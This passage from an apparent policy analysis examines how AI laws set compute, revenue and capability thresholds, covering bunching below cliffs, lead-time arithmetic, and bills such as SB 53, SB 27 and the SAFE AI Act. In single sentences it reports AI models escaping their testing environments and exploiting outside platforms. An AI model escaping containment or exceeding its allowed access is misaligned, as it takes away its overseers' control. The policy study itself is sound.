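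Regulators may not be able to settle the question either, because developers have to notify the European Commission only about models above the threshold. Sallee and Slemrod had the same difficulty at the point where the Gas Guzzler Tax begins. The tax authority's records covered only taxed cars, so they used the environmental regulator's test results, which cover untaxed cars as well. An AI regulator that wanted to detect bunching would need compute totals from developers somewhat below the threshold, for instance from everyone above half of it. Canada introduced similar taxes and rebates by surprise in March 2007, and Sallee and Slemrod found that automakers modified later models that were close to the points where the tax or rebate changed. With compute totals, an AI regulator could look for a similar response. If the number of models just under a threshold jumped soon after a legislature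 announced it, that would be good evidence of bunching, even with small numbers.

### Extra cliffs in California and Europe

SB 53 has a second threshold, at $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only a company above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. A small company therefore takes on fewer duties when it crosses the compute threshold, but takes on the rest all at once if its revenue later passes $500 million.

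Suppose that the additional duties cost $10 million a year and that the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Its profit would then be higher at $500 million in revenue than at any level between $500 million and $550 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in about seven weeks, and its investors probably wouldn't want it to delay growth to avoid the duties. Companies therefore seem unlikely to bunch just below this threshold unless they have stopped growing.

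The revenue threshold's more serious fault is that revenue has little to do with danger. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general thresholds based on developer size, because small organisations can build influential and risky models, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Under SB 53, a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have the lighter duties, however capable its model was.

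The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an additional threshold for companies that modify another company's model. A company generally becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original poses systemic risk, the company takes on the heavier duties for such models. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and expects that few modifications currently reach it.

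The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it is higher for larger models. An update of 4 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold if the original took 1.1 × 10^25, since a third of that is about 3.7 × 10^24, but is far below it if the original took 3 × 10^25. A company that wants to stay under the threshold therefore has a reason to start from the larger model, which will usually be the more capable one. Small changes can also accumulate. If one company adds a quarter to a model's compute and another adds a quarter to the result, the final model has had 56 percent more training compute than the original, although each company added less than a third of the compute of the model it started with.

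A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute, and can't estimate it, must use a third of the general threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example with the larger original, not knowing the compute cuts the company's allowance to a third, so the company has a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

### Cliffs between stages

Capability stages also create abrupt jumps in requirements, often larger ones, because a company with only two or three tiers has to attach a large package of safeguards to each. If a tier brought $60 million of costs at once, a developer with the figures used earlier would give up 30 percent of its training compute to avoid it. In practice, it can't train a model to stop just short of a tier, because nobody knows which tier a model is in until testers have examined it. By then the developer has already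 paid for training, and the cheapest way left to avoid the tier is to adjust the judgement about the test results.

A lot can depend on that judgement even when everyone is honest. Suppose testers think there is a 50 percent chance that Heron has passed the threshold for help with biological weapons. The tier allows only yes or no, so they must round up or down, and the whole $60 million depends on which they choose. Even more was at stake in the original AGI clause, where Microsoft's commercial rights depended on a single declaration. A moratorium on self-improving AI would also make a lot depend on a single judgement.

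The legal scholar Adam Kolber described this kind of rounding in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. Under a smooth law, the outcome changes gradually as the facts do, like a light on a dimmer, while under a bumpy law it jumps, like a light on an ordinary switch. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber 2016) gives the example of Arkansas, where selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence but selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. Kolber stresses that a law's bumpiness doesn't depend on whether it uses a precise rule or a vague standard.

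A threshold works worst when it is vague and crossing it has large consequences. Kolber's later article *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) looks at jurors who must decide whether a driver who killed someone was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter. Recklessness has no units, and the court doesn't normally tell jurors what sentence each verdict would bring. Company staff also lack units when they decide whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon, but they know the consequences because their employer will bear them. Kolber would tell jurors more about sentences so that the line means something to them. For company staff, knowing the consequences is a source of bias, which is a reason to have someone outside the company decide.

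Kolber also points out that a slightly misplaced line distorts outcomes only slightly in a smooth law but can distort them massively in a bumpy one. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because better algorithms make even a perfectly chosen compute threshold outdated within a year or two. A graduated duty would reduce the resulting harm.

### The case for a sharp line

Nearly every field of law still uses sharp lines because they are predictable and easy to apply. Kolber accepts that some bumpiness may be worthwhile if it makes cases easier to decide, limits officials' discretion or gives people fair notice. Sallee and Slemrod similarly say that notches may be justified because they are simple to administer and easy to notice.

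A sharp threshold can also exempt small organisations. Many duties have a fixed cost, such as hiring a lawyer to find out what the law requires, and a graduated duty that starts low imposes that cost even on companies that have to do almost nothing to comply. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples of exemptions from US employment law. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties, and those with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from logging injuries and illnesses.

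According to Sallee and Slemrod, Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen showed in 1985 that a notch can be efficient. A subsidy that begins only at a certain level of consumption can be more efficient than one paid on every unit, because it wastes less money on people who would have bought the product anyway. This argument assumes that the government wants people to reach the threshold. It does not carry over to a compute threshold, which gives developers a reason to stay below it, because the public gains nothing if they use 3 percent less compute in training.

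A smoother law may also be impractical for some requirements. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that legislators could often replace a sharp line in the tax code with a sliding scale. Taxes are sums of money, which a legislature can divide as finely as it likes, and it can vary hours of testing and the size of fines in the same way. But a company either has to publish a safety framework or doesn't, and a regulator that must approve a model before release has to say yes or no.

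When a duty can't be divided, the remaining way to reduce the jump in cost at the threshold is to keep the duty cheap. If crossing 10^26 FLOP cost $200,000 instead of $10 million, developers would find it worth cutting back a model to avoid the duty only if they had planned it less than 0.1 percent above the threshold. Few developers can predict the size of a training run that accurately.

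## Which triggers act too late?

Safeguards can be ready too late even when a threshold is well placed and the developer accepts every duty that follows from crossing it. How much warning a trigger gives depends partly on how early in a model's life cycle anyone can tell that the model has met the trigger.

### One model, from plan to harm

This example uses Heron's sibling, the invented model that California's law covers at 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. The months below and the law that begins to apply at AGI are also invented, but the duties under EU and California law are real.

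| Month | Event | What people can now know | What can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reserves chips | Planned training compute | Notice to the European Commission, within two weeks |
| 2 | Training begins | Intended training compute | The company's status as a "frontier developer" under SB 53 |
| 6 | Training ends | Test scores | A score trigger or a company's capability tier |
| 7 | Staff start using the model | Its effect on the company's own research | For large companies, regular summaries of internal risk, by default every three months |
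| 9 | Release | What the public can get it to do | SB 53's transparency report |
| Later, or never | Somebody declares a stage | Whether the model counts as AGI | A law that begins at AGI |
| Unknown | Harm | The danger itself | An incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

Compute is the earliest trigger because developers have to budget for it. In *Recital 112*, an explanatory paragraph before the AI Act's articles, EU legislators reasoned that a company that reserves computing power up front can know before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold. They particularly wanted early notice of models that developers plan to release openly, since the rules may be harder to apply after release.

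Early knowledge helps only if some duty also starts early. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. But the first document it must publish about that model is the transparency report, which is due at or before release, and use by the company's own staff doesn't count as release. If the sibling's developer is small, it doesn't have to tell California anything about the model for nine months unless there is a serious incident. A large developer must also have a framework that covers extensive internal use. In Europe, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they never release publicly falls outside the AI Act.

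In this example, scores arrive about six months after the compute plan, and they are incomplete. The EU's legislators accepted in *Recital 111* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

Companies can be even later to declare that a stage has been reached. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic didn't declare its research threshold met until November. OpenAI never declared AGI under its contract with Microsoft.

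Harm usually comes last, but it can occur before a model is released. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A duty that begins at release would have come too late for any that involved unreleased models. The announcement recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

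### How far below the danger a trigger must sit

Suppose that danger begins at capability level D, that the best models gain g points a year, and that the response takes L years from the moment a model meets the trigger. Capability rises by gL while everyone is preparing. For the safeguards to be in force when models reach D, the trigger T must satisfy

T ≤ D − gL

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would take 18 months to start. At that rate, models would gain about 21 points (14 × 1.5) during the lag, so the trigger has to be set that far below the danger level.

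Nobody knows what the danger level is. If it were 195, an invented figure, the trigger would have to be at or below 174, which was the record in November 2026. A government that started its response then would be ready around May 2028, just as the best models reached 195. If the government waited for a score of 185, its safeguards would be ready more than nine months after models reached 195.

The rule also makes six months' more warning worth seven points on the index. In the table, the compute plan comes six months before the test scores. A compute trigger can therefore give better protection than a test score, even if it is a cruder proxy, as long as the duties start when the developer makes its plan.

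For compute, the rule uses multiplication instead of subtraction. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, or eightfold in 18 months. On the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of nearly five over the same period. Together these factors multiply to about 38, so a compute trigger must be about 1/38 of the amount that would produce the danger with today's methods. If that amount were 10^28 FLOP, the trigger would have to be about 2.6 × 10^26. Leading models, at roughly 10^27 FLOP, would already be past it.

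All of this treats D and g as known. If they are only best guesses, a trigger at 174 gives about an even chance that the safeguards will be ready in time, because the true values are as likely to be worse than the guess as better. Write σ_D for the standard deviation of the estimate of D, and σ_g for that of g. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the right place for the trigger is

σ = √(σ_D² + L²σ_g²)

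If σ_D is 8 points and σ_g is 4 points a year (both values are invented), σ is √(64 + 36) = 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the trigger has to move down as follows.

| Chance that the safeguards are ready in time | Highest trigger |
|---|---|
| 50% | 174 |
| 80% | 166 |
| 95% | 158 |

At least four models had scored above 158 by September 2026, so a government that wanted 95 percent confidence under these assumptions would already have been late.

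The figure for g may be the less reliable of the two. Between 1 September and 11 November 2026, the best score on the index rose from 162.5 to 174. At the usual rate, that rise would have taken nearly ten months instead of about ten weeks. Epoch AI changed its statistical method during that time, so some of the rise may be due to the change. But if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, then g is growing. Doubling it to 28 points a year would put the trigger at 153, only three points above GPT-5, a model from 2025.

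D is uncertain in a different way, because it is really several numbers. The level of general ability at which a model becomes dangerous may be quite different for biology and for cyberattacks, and both levels depend on how well hospitals, laboratories and network operators have prepared. Better defences would raise D, which would give the regulator more time without slowing anyone's research.

### Late detection, late law and stale thresholds

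One part of the lag L is detection, the time between a model acquiring an ability and somebody establishing that it has. A benchmark run may take two weeks, and a laboratory trial like Anthropic's may take much longer. Capability also rises in jumps. A single release raised the record from 169 to 174, so a trigger set at 170 would not have fired until the record reached 174, losing more than three months of warning.

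The next delay is between when a rule starts to apply and when it can be enforced. The EU's classification rule for models with systemic risk began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026. Developers had duties during that year, but the Commission could not yet fine them for ignoring them. At the usual rate, capability rises 14 points in that time. Stan adds that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, so it can at least act earlier in each new model's life.

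Outdated thresholds are a separate problem. They don't delay the response to models that meet them, but some dangerous models may never do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek's latest models at the time, which fell outside SB 53 although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly supports the law, assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months and therefore expects the law to need repeated updates. Even at that rate, which is half as fast as the middle estimate used earlier, a threshold left unchanged for two years would be nearly three times too high for the ability it once marked.

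### Who can move the number

Europe and California both expected their thresholds to age, but they gave the job of changing them to different bodies.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The Legislature |
| How | A delegated act, a form of secondary legislation | A new statute |
| What prompts a change | The Commission finds it necessary to reflect the state of the art | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, or any legislator's bill |
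| Deadline | None | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| Changed so far | No, still 10^25 FLOP | No, still 10^26 FLOP |

On paper, the Commission's power is much stronger. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, it "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and so far it hasn't made one.

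Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

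Being able to update the threshold faster would not necessarily make it trigger sooner, because the governments pressing the Commission want it raised. A higher threshold suits a law meant to follow the frontier, but it would delay the response to any fixed dangerous ability.

California's legislators considered a quicker way to update SB 53's scope. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company tell before training whether the law covers it. All of these criteria favour compute over scores or stages. The department must also align with any federal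 definition that suits the law's purposes.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments, before most of that summer's incidents. As of August, the state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report from the department, which had until January to submit one. Even a prompt recommendation would have no effect until legislators passed a bill, and they can pass one without waiting for the department's advice. AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, appeared before the recommendations were due.

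### A bill that waits for imminent danger

The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 combines an early trigger with a very late one. Its 10^25 threshold covers a model long before release. But according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

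The figures match those in SB 53, but the timing is different. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and uses that definition to determine what companies must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would require the risk to be imminent before the government could stop anything. Under the lead-time rule, that puts T almost at D, which works only if L is close to zero.

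An order to block a model can work quickly because nobody has to build anything first. This makes the draft far better than a ban defined by its outcome, which nobody can enforce until the harm is done. The delay comes in obtaining the order. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to petition a federal court, which, Hashim notes, would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If a developer released the weights openly before the court ruled, the order would achieve very little.

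Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but wouldn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make such orders harder to obtain than they are now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they audit, so he expects them to compete on price and on how little they bother the client. If he is right, the 72-hour period might seldom start, because an undemanding evaluator is unlikely to find an imminent risk.

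Anthropic defended the draft as a version of policies it had promoted since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling them "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what its proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing AI development were too new to draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded. A company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would accept, and Mowshowitz thought these terms unacceptable even as a compromise.

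A better argument for a high bar is that a government that can block a model on thin evidence can also punish a company it dislikes. Hashim suspects that Anthropic was thinking of its own treatment by the executive branch. The risk of such retaliation is a good reason to involve a court, but the court doesn't need to use an imminence test. A judge could ask whether the danger is likely to arrive before adequate safeguards do, which is the test under the lead-time rule.

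After the backlash, Cimino said the bill's wording on which state laws it would override was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections, but made no firm promise to change the test for blocking a model.

California's November recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This trigger acts late too, but companies would have to develop and verify their shutdown procedures beforehand, so most of the work would be finished before anyone needed it. Shutdown procedures don't help with weights that others have already downloaded.

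### The cost of acting early

A lower trigger acts earlier, but it also puts duties on models that turn out to be harmless. The Center for Data Innovation calls this a "compliance tax" and adds that covering too many models makes it harder to distinguish the few exceptional ones from the many that are merely capable.

How much this matters depends on what the duty costs. In the earlier example, moving the trigger from 174 to 158 starts the duties about 14 months sooner. Suppose the rule then covers 30 more models, all harmless. At $200,000 per model, the cheap duty from the previous section would cost their developers $6 million in total. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the earlier start pays for itself by cutting the chance of one by 0.6 percentage points. A duty costing $10 million per model would total $300 million, so the chance would have to fall by 30 points, which is a lot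 to expect from 14 months' extra warning. Counting deaths or assuming a larger catastrophe would lower both required reductions, but the expensive duty would still need 50 times as much benefit as the cheap one.

Acting early can also lock in rules before anyone understands the risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which hasty rules may entrench ineffective policies while delay leaves society exposed. They think SB 53 can ease this dilemma because its early duties mostly require companies to disclose what they know. In the law's opening findings, legislators also accepted that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

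The worry about entrenchment has some support. The 10^26 threshold outlasted the executive order that introduced it, and three states adopted it. The Commission has kept its own threshold despite having the power to change it. But lenient rules can become entrenched just as easily. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Only Congress could tighten it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, replied that a law that displaces state protections should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

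Evidence from early duties is useful only if it reaches the people who set the threshold. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations. Unless the agencies share their drafts, the department will have to advise on the threshold without the summary.

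## Can duties rise gradually, or several triggers be combined?

To satisfy the lead-time rule, T ≤ D − gL, a legislature could lower the trigger T or shorten the response time L. It could also try to reduce g, the rate at which models gain capability. Two proposals from late 2026, one in Congress and one in California, aim to slow that rate.

### Limits on the pace of progress

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests AI models, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which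 would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because companies would specify the bounds under this wording, the strength of the power depends on CAISI's ability to reject lax ones.

A speed limit on capability growth would give more time to respond, even if nobody knows the level at which models become dangerous. In the earlier example, danger began at 195 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the response took 18 months, so the trigger had to be at or below 174. Halving the pace to seven points a year would raise the highest workable trigger to 184.5.

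But growth is harder to measure than a level, because it is the difference between two uncertain scores. Epoch AI's intervals for leading models imply a standard deviation of about 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Suppose CAISI limited growth to 14 points a year and checked every quarter, allowing 3.5 points each time. A company growing at half the limit would appear to break it in about 27 percent of quarters, and one growing at twice the limit would appear to comply in about 11 percent. Yearly checks would nearly eliminate both errors, but the faster company would gain 28 points before the first check.

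Growth limits have one advantage against gaming. If a company tests its models badly and scores each one five points too low, its measured rate of growth is still correct. To hide excess growth, it would have to understate each new model's score by more than the last.

Inputs such as training compute are easier to count, but limiting them slows progress without stopping it. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or two doublings. On the middle estimate, better methods add the equivalent of another one and a half doublings a year. Freezing compute would therefore remove two of these three and a half doublings. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need chips to test ideas, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to compensate.

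Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, so CAISI would not depend on the companies' own scores. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people expected AI to train more powerful successors by itself as soon as summer 2027. A known start date also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a limit on growth applies from whatever level they have reached by then.

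The sponsors have defended the bill mainly as a replacement for self-regulation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. She describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Maloy argues that developers should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used.

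### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish each month how much computing power they use for reducing risk, for research and development, and for serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

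The bill would cap the share of compute a company may spend on AI that builds more capable AI, and would make the company wait before using a new model internally to train other models. Focal News reports that the California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody must measure | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | The division of compute, and the pace of AI progress |
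| Who measures | Government evaluators inside the companies | The companies, with independent evaluators checking |
| Who controls the limits | CAISI | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Timing | Most measures start after 18 months | Monthly reports, quarterly adjustment |

According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office's wider powers depend on a judgment that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict its automation, require a minimum share of compute for reducing risk, or delay internal use of a new model. Officials would first have to make certain findings and consider less burdensome alternatives. SB 27 therefore attaches numerical limits to something close to a stage trigger, and a company could dispute whether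 AI is advancing "too fast to control" much as it could dispute whether a system is "AGI".

Becker's case for the bill is that self-improvement could produce explosive growth in capabilities. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* quotes Becker's conclusion that "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back". White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports the view of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI safety standards, that companies know of basic safety practices but largely don't follow them because they lack the time and won't risk falling behind. A limit on all companies would ease that pressure, which one company's restraint cannot do.

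Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 because he thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He still expects very good objections to its main provisions, and he reports one from the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who supports other parts of the bill but worries about using fractional compute caps.

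That worry has some basis, because the cap alone limits how a company divides its compute, not how fast its AI improves. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and the cap is 30 percent (both figures are invented). It can use 30 units for self-improvement. If its compute doubles in a year, it can use 60 under the same cap. To hold the company at 30 units, the office would have to cut the share by about a sixth every quarter, from 30 percent to 25, 21, 18 and finally 15. The quarterly reviews make such cuts possible.

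A fractional cap also favours companies with many customers. A developer with 200 units, most of them used to answer the public's questions, could put 60 into self-improvement, while a research company with 80 units could put in only 24. The research company would have a reason to relabel some of its work. When its engineers use its latest model to write training code, the chips running that model are both serving users and doing AI research, so someone has to decide how to classify them.

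The bill would apply only to the five labs moving fastest, which Becker has not named. The sixth-fastest lab would have no cap, so a lab close to fifth place would have a reason to slow down, or at least to appear slower than it was.

### A pause that no threshold required

Companies can also slow down without a law. In November 2026, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait resembles SB 27's waiting period, except that Anthropic chose its length and can drop it.

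Anthropic's delay of one large training run may have achieved little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. At the usual pace, the capabilities index rises about a tenth of a point in three days. The estimate comes from a model and nobody can check it directly, but a low figure makes sense because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors had made no matching commitment.

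This estimate supports SB 27's choice of target, because the bill would limit the research that continued during the delay, and at several companies at once. It also shows that a deadline on one activity can do little when the others continue. Even a strict California limit would leave developers outside the state's jurisdiction free to catch up.

### Two triggers joined by "and" or "or"

Other designs combine two or more ordinary thresholds. The result depends heavily on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. In the table below, a compute threshold catches 70 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones, while a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. All four figures are invented, and the combined rows assume that the two triggers' errors are independent.

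| Duties apply if a model exceeds | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold | 70% | 30% |
| The test threshold | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 56% | 6% |
| Either | 94% | 44% |

Large models tend to score well, so the triggers misclassify some of the same models, and combining them has a smaller effect than in the table. Requiring both still avoids a lot of needless work but misses more dangerous models.

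Heim and Koessler recommend filtering models first by compute and then by evaluations, so that costly safeguards apply only to models that meet both triggers. This spares developers of small models the expense of testing, but it also means that a small model with a dangerous skill is never tested. If the compute threshold is too high, better evaluations won't catch the dangerous models below it.

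SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model that met either of two triggers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the first was training with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the second was matching the ability of such models with less compute. The benchmark for ability was what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could have done in 2024, so the bill would still have covered new models that reached that level through better algorithms.

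The newsletter From the New World objected that start-ups with more efficient models would face the same regulation as industry leaders even if they stayed below the compute limit. The clause was meant to do this, since an equally capable model may be equally dangerous. The objection is stronger against the duties themselves, which were too heavy to impose on a small company just because it had built an efficient model.

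The clause would also have been hard to apply. No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP when legislators were debating it, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one. Grok 3 would have provided a comparison from February 2025, but a model trained with 2025 methods is a poor guide to what the same compute could have produced a year earlier.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that a requirement to pass an evaluation can be enforced only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run evaluations. If the agency cannot test every frontier model in time for its release, it must either delay models or let them through without a proper test.

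### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative compute threshold keeps the evaluators' workload steadier than a fixed one. The law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a definition like this would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number crossing a fixed threshold would grow each year.

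The drawback is that a developer's duties then depend on its rivals. With leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and the law would cover Heron's sibling, the invented model at 1.03 × 10^26. If a rival then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would double and the law would no longer cover the sibling. If the rival kept its compute total secret, the sibling's developer could not tell whether the law still applied to its model.

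A regulator could fix most of this by collecting the totals confidentially and announcing one threshold each January for the coming year. It could also keep a model under the rules until its developer shows that the model is safe, so that older models aren't automatically exempted when newer ones appear. A relative threshold would still be unsuitable for a known danger, because the danger doesn't shrink when a model falls behind its rivals. A law meant to address both known and unknown dangers needs a fixed test for the known ones and a relative threshold for the unknown ones.

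### A monitored level and a prohibited level

Some treaty proposals set two thresholds on one scale. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring.

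The treaty's monitored band would let regulators detect bunching just below a threshold, which the EU and California cannot easily do. Inspectors would already be watching everyone within a factor of 100 of the ban, so a cluster of runs at 9.9 × 10^23 would be obvious.

The treaty's ban still takes effect all at once. At 10^24 FLOP, a developer goes from filing reports to breaking international law, a larger jump than any in the EU or US rules. The treaty's supporters may want such an abrupt change, since they regard models beyond that point as too dangerous to build at all.

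The band also becomes less effective as methods improve. On the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in about four and a half years. Developers could then reach it without entering the monitored band. The draft would also restrict some AI research, which would slow this decline, but inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers study as well as what they train.

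### Rules that attach to the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than models. The trigger would be a measure such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. Much of what worries regulators happens at the company level, including weak security, careless internal use and employees stealing weights. A company trigger covers all of this whichever model is involved, and whether the company spends its compute on training, reasoning or failed experiments.

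The main reply is that developers who spend little can also pose a danger. Bommasani and colleagues made this point about company size in general, and it gets stronger each year as training gets cheaper. A spending rule would miss a start-up that distilled a rival's best model for a few million dollars.

It also matters whether a rule counts spending or revenue. The AI start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product to sell. A spending test could cover such a company once it spent the money, but a revenue test could not.

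Legislators have mostly chosen revenue, but they have had trouble settling on a figure. In July 2025, California's SB 53 had a threshold of $100 million, added to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The threshold was $500 million when Newsom signed the bill that September. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act sets it at $50 million, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that more depends on the threshold there. In California, a company below it still has the lighter duties, while under the federal draft it would not count as a frontier developer at all. Because the federal draft requires companies to meet the revenue test in addition to the other criteria, it would not cover a lab that has investors but no customers.

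### One cheap model under three rules

Take a new invented model, Wren, with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

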